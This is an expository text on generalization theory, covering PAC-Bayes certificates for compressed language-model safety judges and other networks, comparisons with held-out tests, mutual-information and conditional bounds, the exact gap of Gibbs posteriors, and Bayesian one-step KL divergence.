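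Language models have billions of weights, so a bound that covers all of them is vacuous without compression. Under a prior that favours short files, each bit of a rounded model's file adds about 0.69 nats to the KL divergence, and the bound applies to that one model without adding noise to its weights. If the model is adapted from an existing one, the file only has to record the changes. In 2024 Lotfi and colleagues shrank such a file by restricting each update to a low-rank matrix (a technique called LoRA) and then to a random subspace, and obtained non-vacuous bounds on how well a language model predicts text.

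In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) shrank the update much further. Their judges are language models that classify prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. In the most compact version, training adjusts one number per layer, and the learner rounds each number to 2 bits. For a 32-layer judge with 8 billion weights, the numbers take 64 bits and a shared scale takes 16, so the divergence is about 63 nats. Ordinary LoRA updates took between 0.8 and 28 million bits, and their bounds were all vacuous, even with 300,567 examples.

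The table gives some of the tightest bounds from 2025 and 2026. The judge is the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, and the other rows are for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

| Source | Model | Examples in the bound | Bound | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamb and colleagues | Judge, Egida data | 792 | 0.360 | 0.158 |
| Lamb and colleagues | Judge, OpenAI Moderation data | 1,344 | 0.265 | 0.143 |
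| Lamb and colleagues | Judge, Aegis data | 28,984 | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| Lamb and colleagues | Judge, BeaverTails data | 300,567 | 0.169 | 0.162 |
| García-Pérez and colleagues | 4-layer network, 9,946 weights, random prior | 50,000 | 0.738 | – |
| Bazinet and colleagues | ResNet18, prior learned from 60–70% of the training images | the other 30–40% | 0.140 | 0.113 |

The judges' bounds are within 0.03 of the test error on the two larger datasets. The bounds are valid only if the original model, which acts as part of the prior, did not depend on the examples used to compute them. They would not hold if its developers had trained it on some of the same public data. They also stop holding if the system that writes the responses changes.

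García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, believe that their CIFAR-10 bound is the first non-vacuous one for a neural network without a learned prior. The bound is below the 0.9 error rate of random guessing, but the network's training error was already 0.587 because the divergence penalty kept it close to random weights. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, obtained a much better bound with a learned prior, and their final posterior was only 1.6 nats from that prior.

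Other recent work extends the approach to prompts and to reinforcement learning. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) addresses the enormous number of possible prompts. With a uniform prior over prompts of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the KL divergence for a single prompt is 576 nats, and with 500 examples the bound is 0.69 even if the prompt makes no errors on them. More informative priors reduce the KL divergence for plausible prompts. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compresses the weight changes that reinforcement learning makes to a pretrained model, and must account for rewards that depend on randomly generated text.

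### The alternative of a held-out test

Suppose the owner of the running classifier sets aside 1,000 labelled examples, trains on the other 9,000, and finds an error of 0.05 on the held-out ones. The classifier did not depend on those examples, so the bound has no KL term:

kl(0.05‖p) ≤ ln(1/δ)/1,000 = 0.0030.

At δ = 0.05 this gives an error bound of 0.069, compared with 0.107 from the training data. An exact binomial calculation, which Bazinet and colleagues note is the tightest possible, gives 0.063. About 144 held-out examples with the same error rate would be enough to match the training-data bound of 0.107.

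The training-data bound would match 0.069 only if the divergence were below about 22 nats. A learned prior can achieve such a divergence, but then the examples left for the bound serve much the same purpose as a test set. García-Pérez and colleagues avoid learned priors for this reason. They argue that on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10, the method amounts to a more complicated train–test split, because the posterior barely moves from the prior and predicts no better than it. The results of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues on MNIST fit that description, as do those of Bazinet and colleagues on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network with a held-out bound also had the best certificate in the experiments on Recursive PAC-Bayes.

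Bazinet and colleagues use unlabelled data instead of a labelled test set. They bound the error of a simple surrogate model, then add a bound on how often the surrogate and the target network disagree, estimated from fresh unlabelled inputs. Their ResNet18 has a test error of 5.8% on CIFAR-10. The certified upper bound on its error is 28.1% when the surrogate is a PAC-Bayes network, and 17.4% when it is a network trained on a random subset of the images and tested on the rest. Testing the target directly on about 9,000 labelled images, the size of their disagreement set, would give a bound of about 6.6%. Their method is therefore worthwhile only when labels are hard to get and unlabelled inputs are not.

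### When a training-data bound is still worth having

The usual argument for computing bounds from training data is that labels are scarce, and this way every example can serve for both training and certification. Lamb and colleagues tested this by holding out between 0.1% and 50% of each judge's data. Their PAC-Bayes certificates were tighter by up to 0.27 when the held-out share was tiny, but held-out bounds became tighter at around 10% on the two smallest datasets and 1% on Aegis. Ten percent of the smallest dataset is 79 examples. If a judge erred on 15.8% of those, the held-out certificate would be 0.27, compared with 0.36 in the table.

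Holding out data did not clearly harm the judges either. In another test, Lamb and colleagues trained versions of a 1-billion-weight judge and picked one either by its certificate or by its error on a held-out 10% of the data. Across the four datasets, the judges chosen on held-out data had an average test error of 0.209, compared with 0.217 for those chosen by certificate. The difference was larger on the smallest dataset, 0.168 against 0.204, even though the judge chosen on held-out data had trained on fewer examples. Using certificates therefore saved some labels for these judges, but not many. The case for certificates is stronger when someone has already trained a model on all the available data and nobody can collect more.

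Another argument for PAC-Bayes is that the guarantee from a held-out test weakens with every candidate model it compares. If 1,000 candidates are fixed in advance and the best has an error of 0.05 on 1,000 held-out examples, a union bound gives it a certificate of 0.087. The running classifier's PAC-Bayes certificate of 0.107 would be tighter only with more than about 56 million candidates. PAC-Bayes has a real advantage when the search is continuous or adaptive, because nobody can list the candidates beforehand.

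Even a loose certificate can help to choose between models if it rises and falls with the test error. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained more than 600 networks with different settings on a tenth of MNIST, and found a clear positive correlation between the certificate and the randomised predictor's test error. They then used certificates to choose the settings for their other experiments, so they did not need a validation set. Settings that change the prior need a union bound, but with 30,000 examples even 42 million settings would add only 0.0006 to the right side of the kl form. The correlation comes from small networks on an easy task with a learned prior, which already makes the certificate close to a held-out error.

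### Bounds as explanations

A held-out test can show that a network generalises, but not why. A bound might explain why, because it relates the error on new data to a property of the trained network.

Dziugaite and Roy give the best-known example. Standard measures of capacity cannot explain their results. The tightest known upper limit on the VC dimension of their smallest networks was 26 million, but they had only 55,000 training images. The same kind of network can also fit random labels almost perfectly. But when they optimised the PAC-Bayes bound, the network trained on real labels ended with a divergence of 5,144 nats and a training error of 0.028, while the one trained on random labels ended with 201,131 nats and a training error of 0.112. Their explanation is that, on real data, gradient descent finds weights in the middle of a large region of similarly good weights, so no weight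 has to be set precisely and the divergence stays small.

The bound's weakness is that it applies to the network with added noise, not to the trained network whose performance needs explaining. For the network with 471,000 weights, test error was 0.018 after ordinary training and 0.034 with noise added, while the bound was 0.161. Most of the network's success is still unexplained. Dziugaite and Roy also left open whether gradient descent finds such regions in general.

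Compression also explains generalization by simplicity, but the evidence is mixed. Lamb and colleagues report that shorter updates had tighter certificates in almost all of their comparisons. They point out that a held-out bound cannot detect this pattern, since it is the same for a short update and a long one that make the same number of errors. But their formula includes the length of the update, so it produces some of the pattern by construction. Test errors ran the other way. On BeaverTails, the 8-billion-weight judge with an ordinary LoRA update had a test error of 0.141 and a vacuous bound, while the shortest update had a test error of 0.162 and a bound of 0.169. The theory explains why the simpler judge does well, but not why the more complex one does better.

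Bounds based on weight norms could give an explanation that is easier to understand. The bounds that Yi and colleagues study grow with the size of the weight matrices and shrink as the network's margin grows. Norm-based bounds are usually far too loose to certify anything. Bazinet and colleagues computed a recent one for a network with a 0.5% test error on MNIST and got a value of more than 300 million percent.

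A more basic objection applies even to a tight bound. A learner generalises well only if its training error is low and the gap between training and test error is small, and a bound explains the gap. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* argues that no such theory can also explain why the prior suited the problem well enough for the training error to be low. For networks that learn to recognise digits from 55,000 examples, the bound shows that good weights occupy a large region near the starting point, but not why this is true of real problems.

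García-Pérez and colleagues doubt that PAC-Bayes in its current form can explain the success of deep learning. They argue that the divergence grows with the number of weights, although a network effectively varies in far fewer directions. The published results support this only in part. García-Pérez and colleagues' CIFAR-10 bound rose from 0.738 to 0.758 when the network grew from 9,946 to 315,722 weights, and in Dziugaite and Roy's experiments a fivefold increase in weights raised the divergence by only two-thirds. With networks larger than these, García-Pérez and colleagues got vacuous bounds and a divergence of zero, which means that training had left the posterior at the prior.

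## The average gap, measured by the information a model keeps about its data

A PAC-Bayes certificate applies to one sample and one posterior. Averaging the gap over all the samples a learner might have drawn gives up this certificate, but it removes the failure probability δ, the best prior has a known form, and there is an exact formula for the gap of Gibbs posteriors. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) notes that testing a model on one fresh example is enough for an unbiased estimate of its error. Averaged bounds are useful for understanding what makes the gap large or small.

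### From the KL term to mutual information

Write S for the training sample, ρ_S for the posterior that the learner forms from it, and W for a model drawn from ρ_S. Averaging the derivation of Catoni's bound over samples makes Markov's inequality unnecessary, so ln(1/δ) drops out. For a prior π fixed in advance and losses between 0 and 1,

average gap ≤ E_S[KL(ρ_S‖π)]/λ + λ/8n.

In Catoni's bound, the learner must fix λ before seeing the data. For the average gap, the bound uses the average divergence, which doesn't depend on the sample drawn, so no union bound is needed to choose the best λ. The average gap is then at most √(E_S[KL(ρ_S‖π)]/2n).

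To find the best prior, let ρ̄ be the average of the posteriors over all samples. Writing ln(ρ_S/π) as ln(ρ_S/ρ̄) + ln(ρ̄/π) and averaging gives

E_S[KL(ρ_S‖π)] = I(W;S) + KL(ρ̄‖π).

Only the second term depends on the prior, and it is zero when π is the average posterior ρ̄, the oracle prior from earlier. The remaining term is the mutual information I(W;S), which measures how much information the output model contains about its training sample.

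In the earlier Gaussian comparison, the oracle prior's 0.34 nats are the mutual information. The other 1.60 nats under N(0,1) arise because that prior is wider than the average posterior and centred in the wrong place. For the running classifier, suppose again that the 200 nats come from about 49 well-determined parameters. The mutual information is then about ½ ln 2 per parameter, or 17 nats in total, and the limit on the average gap falls from 0.100 to 0.029. The 0.029 limit is not a certificate, because it relies on the oracle prior.

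### The square-root bound and its condition

Russo and Zou first used mutual information in this way, to limit the bias that arises when an analyst looks at the data before choosing what to report. Their result covered a finite set of models. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, extended it to infinite sets and stated it in terms of I(W;S):

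|average gap| ≤ √( 2σ² I(W;S) / n ).

The proof compares two ways of pairing models with samples. In the real pairing, W comes from the posterior for S. In the decoupled pairing, W meets an independent sample, so its average loss on that sample equals its expected risk. The change-of-measure inequality, with the real pairing as ρ, the decoupled pairing as π and h = λ(L(W) − L̂(W)), gives

λ × average gap ≤ I(W;S) + ln E_decoupled[ exp(λ(L(W) − L̂(W))) ] ≤ I(W;S) + λ²σ²/2n.

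Dividing by λ and choosing λ = √(2n·I(W;S))/σ gives the bound. Repeating the argument with −h covers a negative gap.

The last inequality in the proof requires every model's loss to meet the sub-Gaussian condition introduced earlier for log loss, with σ² in place of s². The condition must hold for both positive and negative t so that the bound also covers negative gaps. Averaging the loss over n independent examples divides σ² by n. A loss between a and b meets the condition with σ = (b − a)/2. Counting errors gives a loss of 0 or 1, so σ = 1/2 and the bound is √(I(W;S)/(2n)). The Gaussian example still does not meet the condition, because no single σ works for every w.

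There are several ways to limit the information. If the learner can output only k different models, I(W;S) is at most ln k. Adding noise to the data before training, or rounding the weights afterwards, never increases I(W;S). When a learner uses the same sample in several steps, the total information is at most the sum of the information each step reveals about the sample, given the outputs of the earlier steps.

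Turning the average into a guarantee for one run is expensive. Xu and Raginsky show that a single drawn model has a gap of at most α, with probability at least 1 − β, if

n ≥ (8σ²/α²)( I(W;S)/β + ln(2/β) ).

The information is divided by β, whereas in a PAC-Bayes bound the failure probability appears only inside a logarithm. For the classifier, with 17 nats and β = 0.05, α is 0.26. The square-root PAC-Bayes bound gives 0.102 even with the full 200 nats, but it covers the posterior's average rather than a single drawn model.

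### Measuring information one example at a time

If the learner outputs the sample mean, W is a fixed function of S, and for continuous data I(W;S) is infinite. But the sample mean generalizes well. Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, avoid the infinity by applying the decoupling argument to each training example Zᵢ separately. Their bound is

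|average gap| ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ √( 2σ² I(W;Zᵢ) ).

For independent examples, the terms I(W;Zᵢ) add up to at most I(W;S), so the new bound is never worse than the old one. The sample mean of 100 observations contains only ½ ln(100/99) ≈ 0.005 nats of information about any one of them.

Bu and colleagues also relax the sub-Gaussian condition, requiring it to hold only on average over the decoupled pairs, so their bound applies to the Gaussian example. With half squared error, noise of variance 1 and n = 100, the sample mean has an average gap of 0.01, and their bound is about 0.07. The bound shrinks only as 1/√n, while the gap shrinks as 1/n, so at n = 10,000 the bound is about 70 times the gap.

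### Guessing which examples the learner used

Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, changed what the information is about. They use the same pairs of training and ghost examples as Grünwald and colleagues, with a fair coin deciding which member of each pair the learner trains on. The conditional mutual information, or CMI, is the information that the output model carries about the coin flips when all 2n examples are known. For losses between 0 and 1,

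|average gap| ≤ √( 2·CMI/n ).

The CMI is finite for every learner because n coin flips contain only n ln 2 nats, but the bound can still be vacuous. Harutyunyan, Raginsky and colleagues (2021) observe in *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms* that the weights of a deterministic learner usually reveal every flip, because each choice of training set leads to different weights. The CMI is then n ln 2 and the bound is √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.18.

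Their alternative is to compute, for each pair, the information that the predictions on its two members contain about its coin flip, and then average √(2 × information) over the pairs. Both predictions are necessary. A learner that memorises its training set and gives the same answer everywhere else has a gap, but its predictions on the ghost examples alone contain no information about the flips. Using one pair at a time gives the tightest of their bounds. This bound is also the easiest to estimate, because it involves only two predictions and one coin flip. In their experiments it followed the true gap closely, even for a network with 3 million parameters, trained deterministically on 4,000 examples, that had a gap of 1%.

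This bound is tighter when the errors always fall on the same examples. Suppose a network fits its training data perfectly and errs on 1% of new cases. If the errors come from hard examples that it always misses when they are left out of training, about 2% of pairs contain one. The predictions reveal the flip for those pairs and nothing for the rest, so the bound is 0.023. If the errors instead fall at random on any left-out example, the predictions reveal a little about every pair's flip. The square root enlarges these small amounts, so the bound is 0.118.

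Estimating either figure takes repeated training runs and labelled examples held out from training. Someone with those resources could measure the gap directly, so the method is more useful for explaining a gap than for certifying it. *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (2026) derives the mutual-information and conditional bounds from a single construction of the paired sample, with free parameters that can be tuned to tighten the bounds.

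### The exact gap of the Gibbs posterior

For the Gibbs posterior, Aminian, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Gibbs Algorithm with Symmetrized KL information*, replaced the inequality with an equation:

average gap = I_SKL(W;S)/γ.

The symmetrised KL information I_SKL is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the real pairing of models with samples and the decoupled one. One direction is the mutual information, and the other is called the lautum information ("mutual" spelled backwards).

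The proof is short. Taking logarithms of the Gibbs posterior gives

ln ρ_S(w) = ln π(w) − γ L̂(w) − ln V(S),

where V(S) is the normalising constant. The definition of I_SKL gives

I_SKL(W;S) = E_real[ ln(ρ_S(W)/ρ̄(W)) ] − E_decoupled[ ln(ρ_S(W)/ρ̄(W)) ].

Both pairings contain the same models and the same samples, matched differently. Any term that depends only on the model or only on the sample therefore has the same average in both, so ln ρ̄, ln π and ln V(S) all cancel. This leaves

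I_SKL(W;S) = γ( E_decoupled[L̂(W)] − E_real[L̂(W)] ).

In the decoupled pairing, the average loss on the sample is the expected risk, so the bracket is the average gap.

The derivation does not require independent examples or a bounded loss. *Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm* (Aminian, Bu and colleagues, 2022) requires only that the loss is non-negative. For dependent data, the expected risk is the average loss on a fresh sample with the same dependence.

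The Gaussian example shows the formula at work. Hold the true mean fixed, let the loss be half squared error, and set n = γ = 100, so that the Gibbs posterior is the Bayes posterior. Across samples, the posterior mean varies with variance n/(n+1)² = 0.0098, and each posterior has variance 1/(n+1) = 0.0099. The mutual information depends on the ratio of these variances, n/(n+1) = 0.990, and equals

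I(W;S) = ½ ln(1 + n/(n+1)) = 0.344 nats.

The lautum information is 0.646, so I_SKL is 0.990. Dividing by 100 gives an average gap of 1/(n+1) = 0.0099, which matches the earlier direct calculation.

The model need not be correct. If the noise has variance 4 but the model assumes 1, the posterior has the same width and its mean varies more from sample to sample. I_SKL rises to 3.96 and the gap to 0.0396, and both figures are exact.

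Dependence between examples can make the gap far larger. Suppose all 100 measurements in a sample come from the same instrument, and each instrument has its own random offset with variance 1. The formula then gives a gap of 1.0 nats for samples taken with a new instrument, about a hundred times the gap for independent measurements.

The formula requires the exact Gibbs posterior. In the Gaussian example, if an approximation has the right mean but twice the variance, the true gap is still 0.0099, because spreading the posterior symmetrically around its mean adds the same amount to the training loss and the expected loss. But I_SKL halves, so the formula would give 0.005. Posteriors for neural networks are usually approximate, so dividing their I_SKL by γ does not give their gap.

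### Rates of 1/n and 1/√n

For a loss between 0 and 1, a learner that kept the same 0.344 nats of information about its data would have a square-root bound of √(0.344/200) = 0.041. That bound does not apply to half squared error, but the individual-sample method of Bu and colleagues does apply and gives a bound of about 0.05. The exact gap is 0.0099.

The square-root bound becomes looser relative to the exact value as n grows. If γ = n, the mutual information in the Gaussian example stays near ½ ln 2 = 0.347 nats as the sample grows. The bound divides this number by 2n and takes the square root, while the exact formula divides I_SKL by n. At n = 10,000, the bound is 0.0042 and the exact value is 0.0001.

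The two also respond differently to γ. In the table, n is fixed at 100, and the square-root column is calculated from the same information for a loss between 0 and 1.

| γ | I(W;S) in nats | Exact gap, half squared error | Square-root bound, loss in [0,1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.044 | 0.0091 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 0.344 | 0.0099 | 0.041 |
| 1,000 | 1.20 | 0.0100 | 0.077 |
| 10,000 | 2.31 | 0.0100 | 0.107 |
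| no limit (the sample mean) | infinite | 0.0100 | vacuous |

As γ grows, the posterior narrows until the model identifies the sample mean exactly. The information the model keeps about its data grows without limit, but the gap barely changes, because narrowing the posterior reduces its noise without changing how it depends on the data.

Combining the exact formula with the square-root bound gives a faster rate than the latter alone. Since I_SKL is at least I(W;S), the mutual information is at most γ times the gap. Substituting this into the Xu–Raginsky bound and solving for the gap gives

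average gap ≤ 2σ²γ/n,

which is γ/2n for losses between 0 and 1. Raginsky and colleagues had obtained the same limit in 2016 by another route. For γ = 100 and n = 10,000 it is 0.005. An older argument uses the fact that a Gibbs posterior with a bounded loss is differentially private, which limits its information to 2γ nats and the gap to √(γ/n) = 0.1. Zhu and Bu (2024), in *Information-theoretic Analysis of the Gibbs Algorithm*, showed that for fixed γ the mutual and lautum information become equal as n grows, which halves the limit again to γ/4n. A learner that guesses the outcome of a fair coin attains this value, so no general bound can improve on it.

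These limits shrink as 1/n only if γ stays fixed, and then the posterior eventually stops changing as data are added. In the Gaussian example with γ = 10, the posterior variance is 1/11 for any number of observations. The gap goes to zero because the posterior converges to a distribution that doesn't depend on the particular sample, not because it converges to the true mean. If γ = n, as in Bayes' rule, the limit γ/(2n) is ½ at every sample size. Information about the true parameter is a different quantity, which grows as ½ ln n in regular one-parameter models.

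A learner therefore has to choose γ to balance the gap against the training error. For a Gibbs posterior with a uniform prior over k models, Xu and Raginsky bound the expected risk by that of the best model plus (ln k)/γ + γ/(2n). With 100 classifiers and 10,000 examples, the bound is smallest at γ = 303, where the randomised predictor's average error rate is at most 0.030 above that of the best classifier.

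For private learners other than the Gibbs posterior, *On the Generalization Error of Differentially Private Algorithms via Typicality* (Liu, Shiu and colleagues, 2026) derives explicit, easily computed bounds on the mutual information. It also bounds a second measure, maximal leakage, which gives guarantees that hold with high probability as well as on average.

### Accurate learners that must reveal their data

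The sample mean shows that a learner can reveal a great deal about its data and still generalize, and on some problems every accurate learner must do so. The best-studied cases come from stochastic convex optimization, where the loss on each example is a convex function of w and the learner looks for a w with low expected risk. Gradient methods solve these problems with a number of examples that does not depend on the dimension d.

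*Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (Haghifam et al., 2022) constructs problems of this kind on which the information bounds fail for gradient descent. *Sample-Conditioned Hypothesis Stability Sharpens Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (Wang and Mao, 2023) reports that each existing bound, including the individual-sample, conditional and prediction-based versions, fails to vanish on at least one of these problems. It fixes this by adding a measure of how much the learned model changes when one training example changes. Stability arguments of this type can guarantee a gap of order 1/n without using information measures.

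Adding noise to gradient descent does not solve the problem for bounds based on I(W;S). In *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, Livni (2023) proved that for every learner that reaches a useful accuracy with a sample size independent of d, there is a distribution on which I(W;S) grows in proportion to d. Enough noise to remove the information also ruins the accuracy. The loss in his proof is ‖w − z‖², so the task is again to estimate a mean, but in many dimensions.

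*Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to conditional mutual information (CMI). A learner with excess risk ε must have a CMI of order at least 1/ε² in general and 1/ε for strongly convex losses. The best learners need the same order of examples, so the information per example never shrinks, and the bound √(2·CMI/n) stays constant while the true gap goes to zero.

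*An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (Yueksel, 2026) shows that bounds based on a model's predictions or losses have the same limitation, even though these reveal less than its weights. The paper measures the information in only the difference between the two losses in each pair, which is the least of any standard version. At the optimal sample size, every accurate learner in a class that includes ridge-regularized logistic regression still reveals a constant fraction of a bit per pair on some distribution.

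Estimating a mean shows how the information bound can be much larger than the average gap. Suppose the examples are random corners of a cube in 6,400 dimensions, scaled to length 1, and the learner outputs the average w of 100 of them. The loss on an example z is ½‖w‖² minus the inner product of w and z. In each pair, the training example's loss is about 0.010 lower than that of its ghost, the example the learner did not use. The other training examples add noise of only about 0.002 to this difference, so an observer can almost always tell from the losses which example the learner used. The average gap is also 0.010, but the information bound exceeds the whole range of the loss because mutual information depends on how reliably the training example can be identified, regardless of how small the difference in loss is.

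Scaling the bound by the typical size of the loss differences instead of their range restores the right order of magnitude. But Yueksel points out that the root-mean-square difference is already a bound of that order without any information term. Adding noise to the observed differences helps only gradually, since noise as large as the excess risk still leaves a constant fraction of a bit of information per pair. Differential privacy does not help much either, because under his conditions an accurate learner's privacy parameter must stay above a constant, unless the learner has a substantial chance of breaking the privacy guarantee altogether.

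*Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi, 2025) bounds the gap using the CMI of a compressed model. The compression projects the learned weights onto a few random directions, rounds the result with some noise, and maps it back to the original space. The bound adds an allowance for how much this compression changes the gap. On the counterexamples of Attias and colleagues and of Livni, the bound shrinks as 1/√n. For estimating a mean, the true gap shrinks as 1/n, so the bound is still loose there.

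Sefidgaran and colleagues conclude that memorisation is not necessary for good generalization, because every learner has a counterpart that does not memorise and has a comparable gap. This does not contradict the lower bounds, which concern accuracy, because a learner can have a small gap without being accurate. For example, a learner that ignores its data has a gap of zero.

### Rates from singular learning theory

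Mutual information describes how the output varies with the sample, while singular learning theory describes the shape of the model family near its best predictors. Wang and Yang used singular learning theory to obtain rates for the excess risk of Gibbs posteriors. The central quantity is the real log canonical threshold, written c here, which is the coefficient of ln n in their earlier result. Roughly, the prior probability of models with excess risk below a small ε is proportional to ε^c, so a small c means good models occupy a relatively large region. In a regular model with d parameters, c is d/2.

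A model with two parameters a and b shows how c can be smaller. If a and b are two separate means whose true values are zero, the excess risk is ½(a² + b²) and c is 1. If the model instead predicts a single mean ab, whose true value is zero, the excess risk is ½a²b² and c is ½. The data then only need to determine the product ab, and every point with a = 0 or b = 0 predicts perfectly.

Wang and Yang's bound holds with high probability for a single sample. If γ is a small enough fixed fraction of n and the excess loss satisfies a version of the Bernstein condition, the posterior's average excess risk is at most a constant times (c ln n)/n, plus terms of order 1/n. They check the condition for squared error with bounded predictions and for logistic loss when the labels are noisy enough.

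For matrix completion, which means filling in a table of ratings from a few noisy entries, c can be calculated exactly. With 1,000 users, 100 films, a factorisation of inner dimension 10 and a true rank of 2, c is 1,490, while half the number of parameters is 5,500. For a neural network with rectified linear units, c is at most half the number of parameters in the smallest network that computes the true function. If that network has 10 inputs, 5 hidden units and one output, c is at most 30.5, even if the trained network has 1,000 hidden units and 12,001 parameters. This assumes that such a small network exists, so the bound does not explain why real problems have simple solutions.

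The constants make these results useful for comparing rates but not for certifying a model. In the matrix example, if ratings lie between −1 and 1 and the noise has variance 1, the excess risk can never exceed 4, but the leading term of the bound stays above 4 until there are about 700,000 observations, seven times the number of entries in the table. Another term shrinks relative to the leading one only when n is far larger, because it grows with the square of the inner dimension. The logarithm is also sometimes unnecessary. In the Gaussian example at n = 10,000, (c ln n)/n is 0.00046, while the randomised predictor's true excess risk is 0.0001.

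## What the divergence between successive posteriors measures

A Bayesian learner who updates after every example produces a sequence of posteriors, and the one-step KL, KL(ρₙ₊₁‖ρₙ), measures how far the latest example moved the posterior. If the model is well-specified and the true parameter is drawn from the prior, the one-step KL equals, on average, the extra log loss the learner incurs on that example because it does not know the true parameter.

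From here on, W stands for that true parameter. In the bounds on the average gap, W stood for the model the learner drew from its posterior.

### The one-step identity

Let p(z|w) be the probability that model w gives to outcome z, and let pₙ(z) be the posterior predictive's probability for it. When the next example turns out to be z, Bayes' rule gives

ρₙ₊₁(w)/ρₙ(w) = p(z|w)/pₙ(z).

Taking logarithms and averaging over the new posterior gives

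KL(ρₙ₊₁‖ρₙ) = −ln pₙ(z) − E_ρₙ₊₁[−ln p(z|w)].

The one-step KL is the log loss of the forecast made before seeing z, minus the average log loss of the updated posterior's models on the same z. This holds for any z, whether or not the model is correct. *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter* (2020) works out the formula for a learner that estimates the frequencies of categories.

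The assumptions matter when we average over z. Because W came from the prior and the data came from W, the distribution of W given the first n examples is ρₙ. Drawing W from ρₙ and then an example from p(·|W) produces the same pairs, with the same probabilities, as drawing an example from pₙ and then a model from ρₙ₊₁. The last term therefore averages to the log loss of the true model, and

E[KL(ρₙ₊₁‖ρₙ)] = E[−ln pₙ(Zₙ₊₁)] − E[−ln p(Zₙ₊₁|W)] = I(W;Zₙ₊₁|Z₁…Zₙ).

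The middle expression is the excess log loss of the posterior predictive on the next example. The last expression is the information this example carries about W, given the earlier examples.

The equality can be checked with a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9 under model A and 0.1 under model B, where the prior gives each model probability 0.5. Either outcome produces the two-model update calculated earlier, with a one-step KL of 0.368 nats. The posterior predictive gives each side probability 0.5, so its loss is 0.693. Someone who knows the true model has an average loss of 0.325, which is lower by the same 0.368. The reverse divergence, KL(ρₙ‖ρₙ₊₁), is 0.511 here, so the identity holds only for KL(new‖old).

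Suppose the first flip is heads. A second head moves the probability of A from 0.9 to 0.988, a one-step KL of 0.066, while a tail moves it back to 0.5, a one-step KL of 0.511. The second flip is heads with probability 0.82, so the average KL is 0.146, which is the excess loss at this stage. The tail moves the posterior much further than the head does, but it leaves the learner less certain. *Information Theory and Statistics* (2015), which credits Lindley with introducing this measure of information in 1956, notes that a single observation can bring information and still increase uncertainty. On average, though, the KL equals the expected fall in the posterior's entropy, which is also 0.146 here.

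In the Gaussian example, with posterior mean m after n observations,

KL(ρₙ₊₁‖ρₙ) = ½[ ln((n+2)/(n+1)) − 1/(n+2) + (n+1)(z − m)²/(n+2)² ].

The squared distance (z − m)² averages (n+2)/(n+1), so the last two terms cancel and the expected one-step KL is ½ ln((n+2)/(n+1)). At n = 100 this is 0.0049, which equals the excess risk of the posterior predictive in the earlier table. The KL from a single observation varies widely. It is 0.00002 for an observation at the posterior mean and 0.044 for one 3 units away. About two-thirds of observations give less than the average.

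### Inputs, labels and other forecasts

When each example consists of an input X and a label Y, its information about W has two parts:

I(W;Zₙ₊₁|Z₁…Zₙ) = I(W;Xₙ₊₁|Z₁…Zₙ) + I(W;Yₙ₊₁|Xₙ₊₁,Z₁…Zₙ).

Only the part of the divergence that comes from the label is excess log loss in predicting labels. The identity therefore requires inputs that carry no information about W, which *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) assumes. Ordinary regression models and classifiers usually make this assumption too, because their parameters describe only how labels depend on inputs. If the inputs came from the Gaussian example and the labels were fair coin flips, the one-step KL at n = 100 would still be 0.0049, but there would be nothing to learn about the labels.

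Jeon and Van Roy also show that no forecast does better on average than the posterior predictive pₙ, because the average excess loss of any forecast q equals that of pₙ plus KL(pₙ‖q). The expected one-step KL is therefore the lowest average excess log loss that any learner, Bayesian or not, can reach when the truth is drawn from the prior.

A learner can compute the expected one-step KL for an input before it sees the label. It equals the average KL divergence from each model's forecast to the posterior predictive. In the coin example, both models' forecasts are 0.368 nats from the even forecast. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) derives this form for BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), a score for choosing which inputs to label. A learner can estimate this average from the predictions of sampled models, without a formula for the posterior's density.

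### How much one more example helps

The one-step KL measures the remaining excess loss, and one more observation removes only a small fraction of it. In the Gaussian example at n = 100, one more observation lowers the posterior predictive's excess loss by about 1%.

An example can improve the forecast of a fresh label only through the information it carries about that label. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* shows that the expected improvement of an ideal Bayesian forecast equals this information, and that this information cannot exceed what the example carries about the unknown target.

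*On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (2011) studies these two kinds of information separately. In the Gaussian example, 100 observations carry 2.31 nats about the mean but only 0.342 nats about the next observation. As data accumulate, information about the mean grows without limit, while information about the next observation never exceeds ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.347 nats, the excess loss of a forecaster with no data.

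### Adding up the steps

The chain rule for mutual information adds the expected steps together:

I(W;Z₁…Zₙ) = I(W;Z₁) + I(W;Z₂|Z₁) + … + I(W;Zₙ|Z₁…Zₙ₋₁).

The left side is the expected divergence of ρₙ from the prior, and the right side is the total excess log loss of a learner who forecasts the examples one at a time. *Mutual information, metric entropy and cumulative relative entropy risk* (Haussler and Opper, 1997) bounds this total, including for some models whose posteriors do not become approximately normal.

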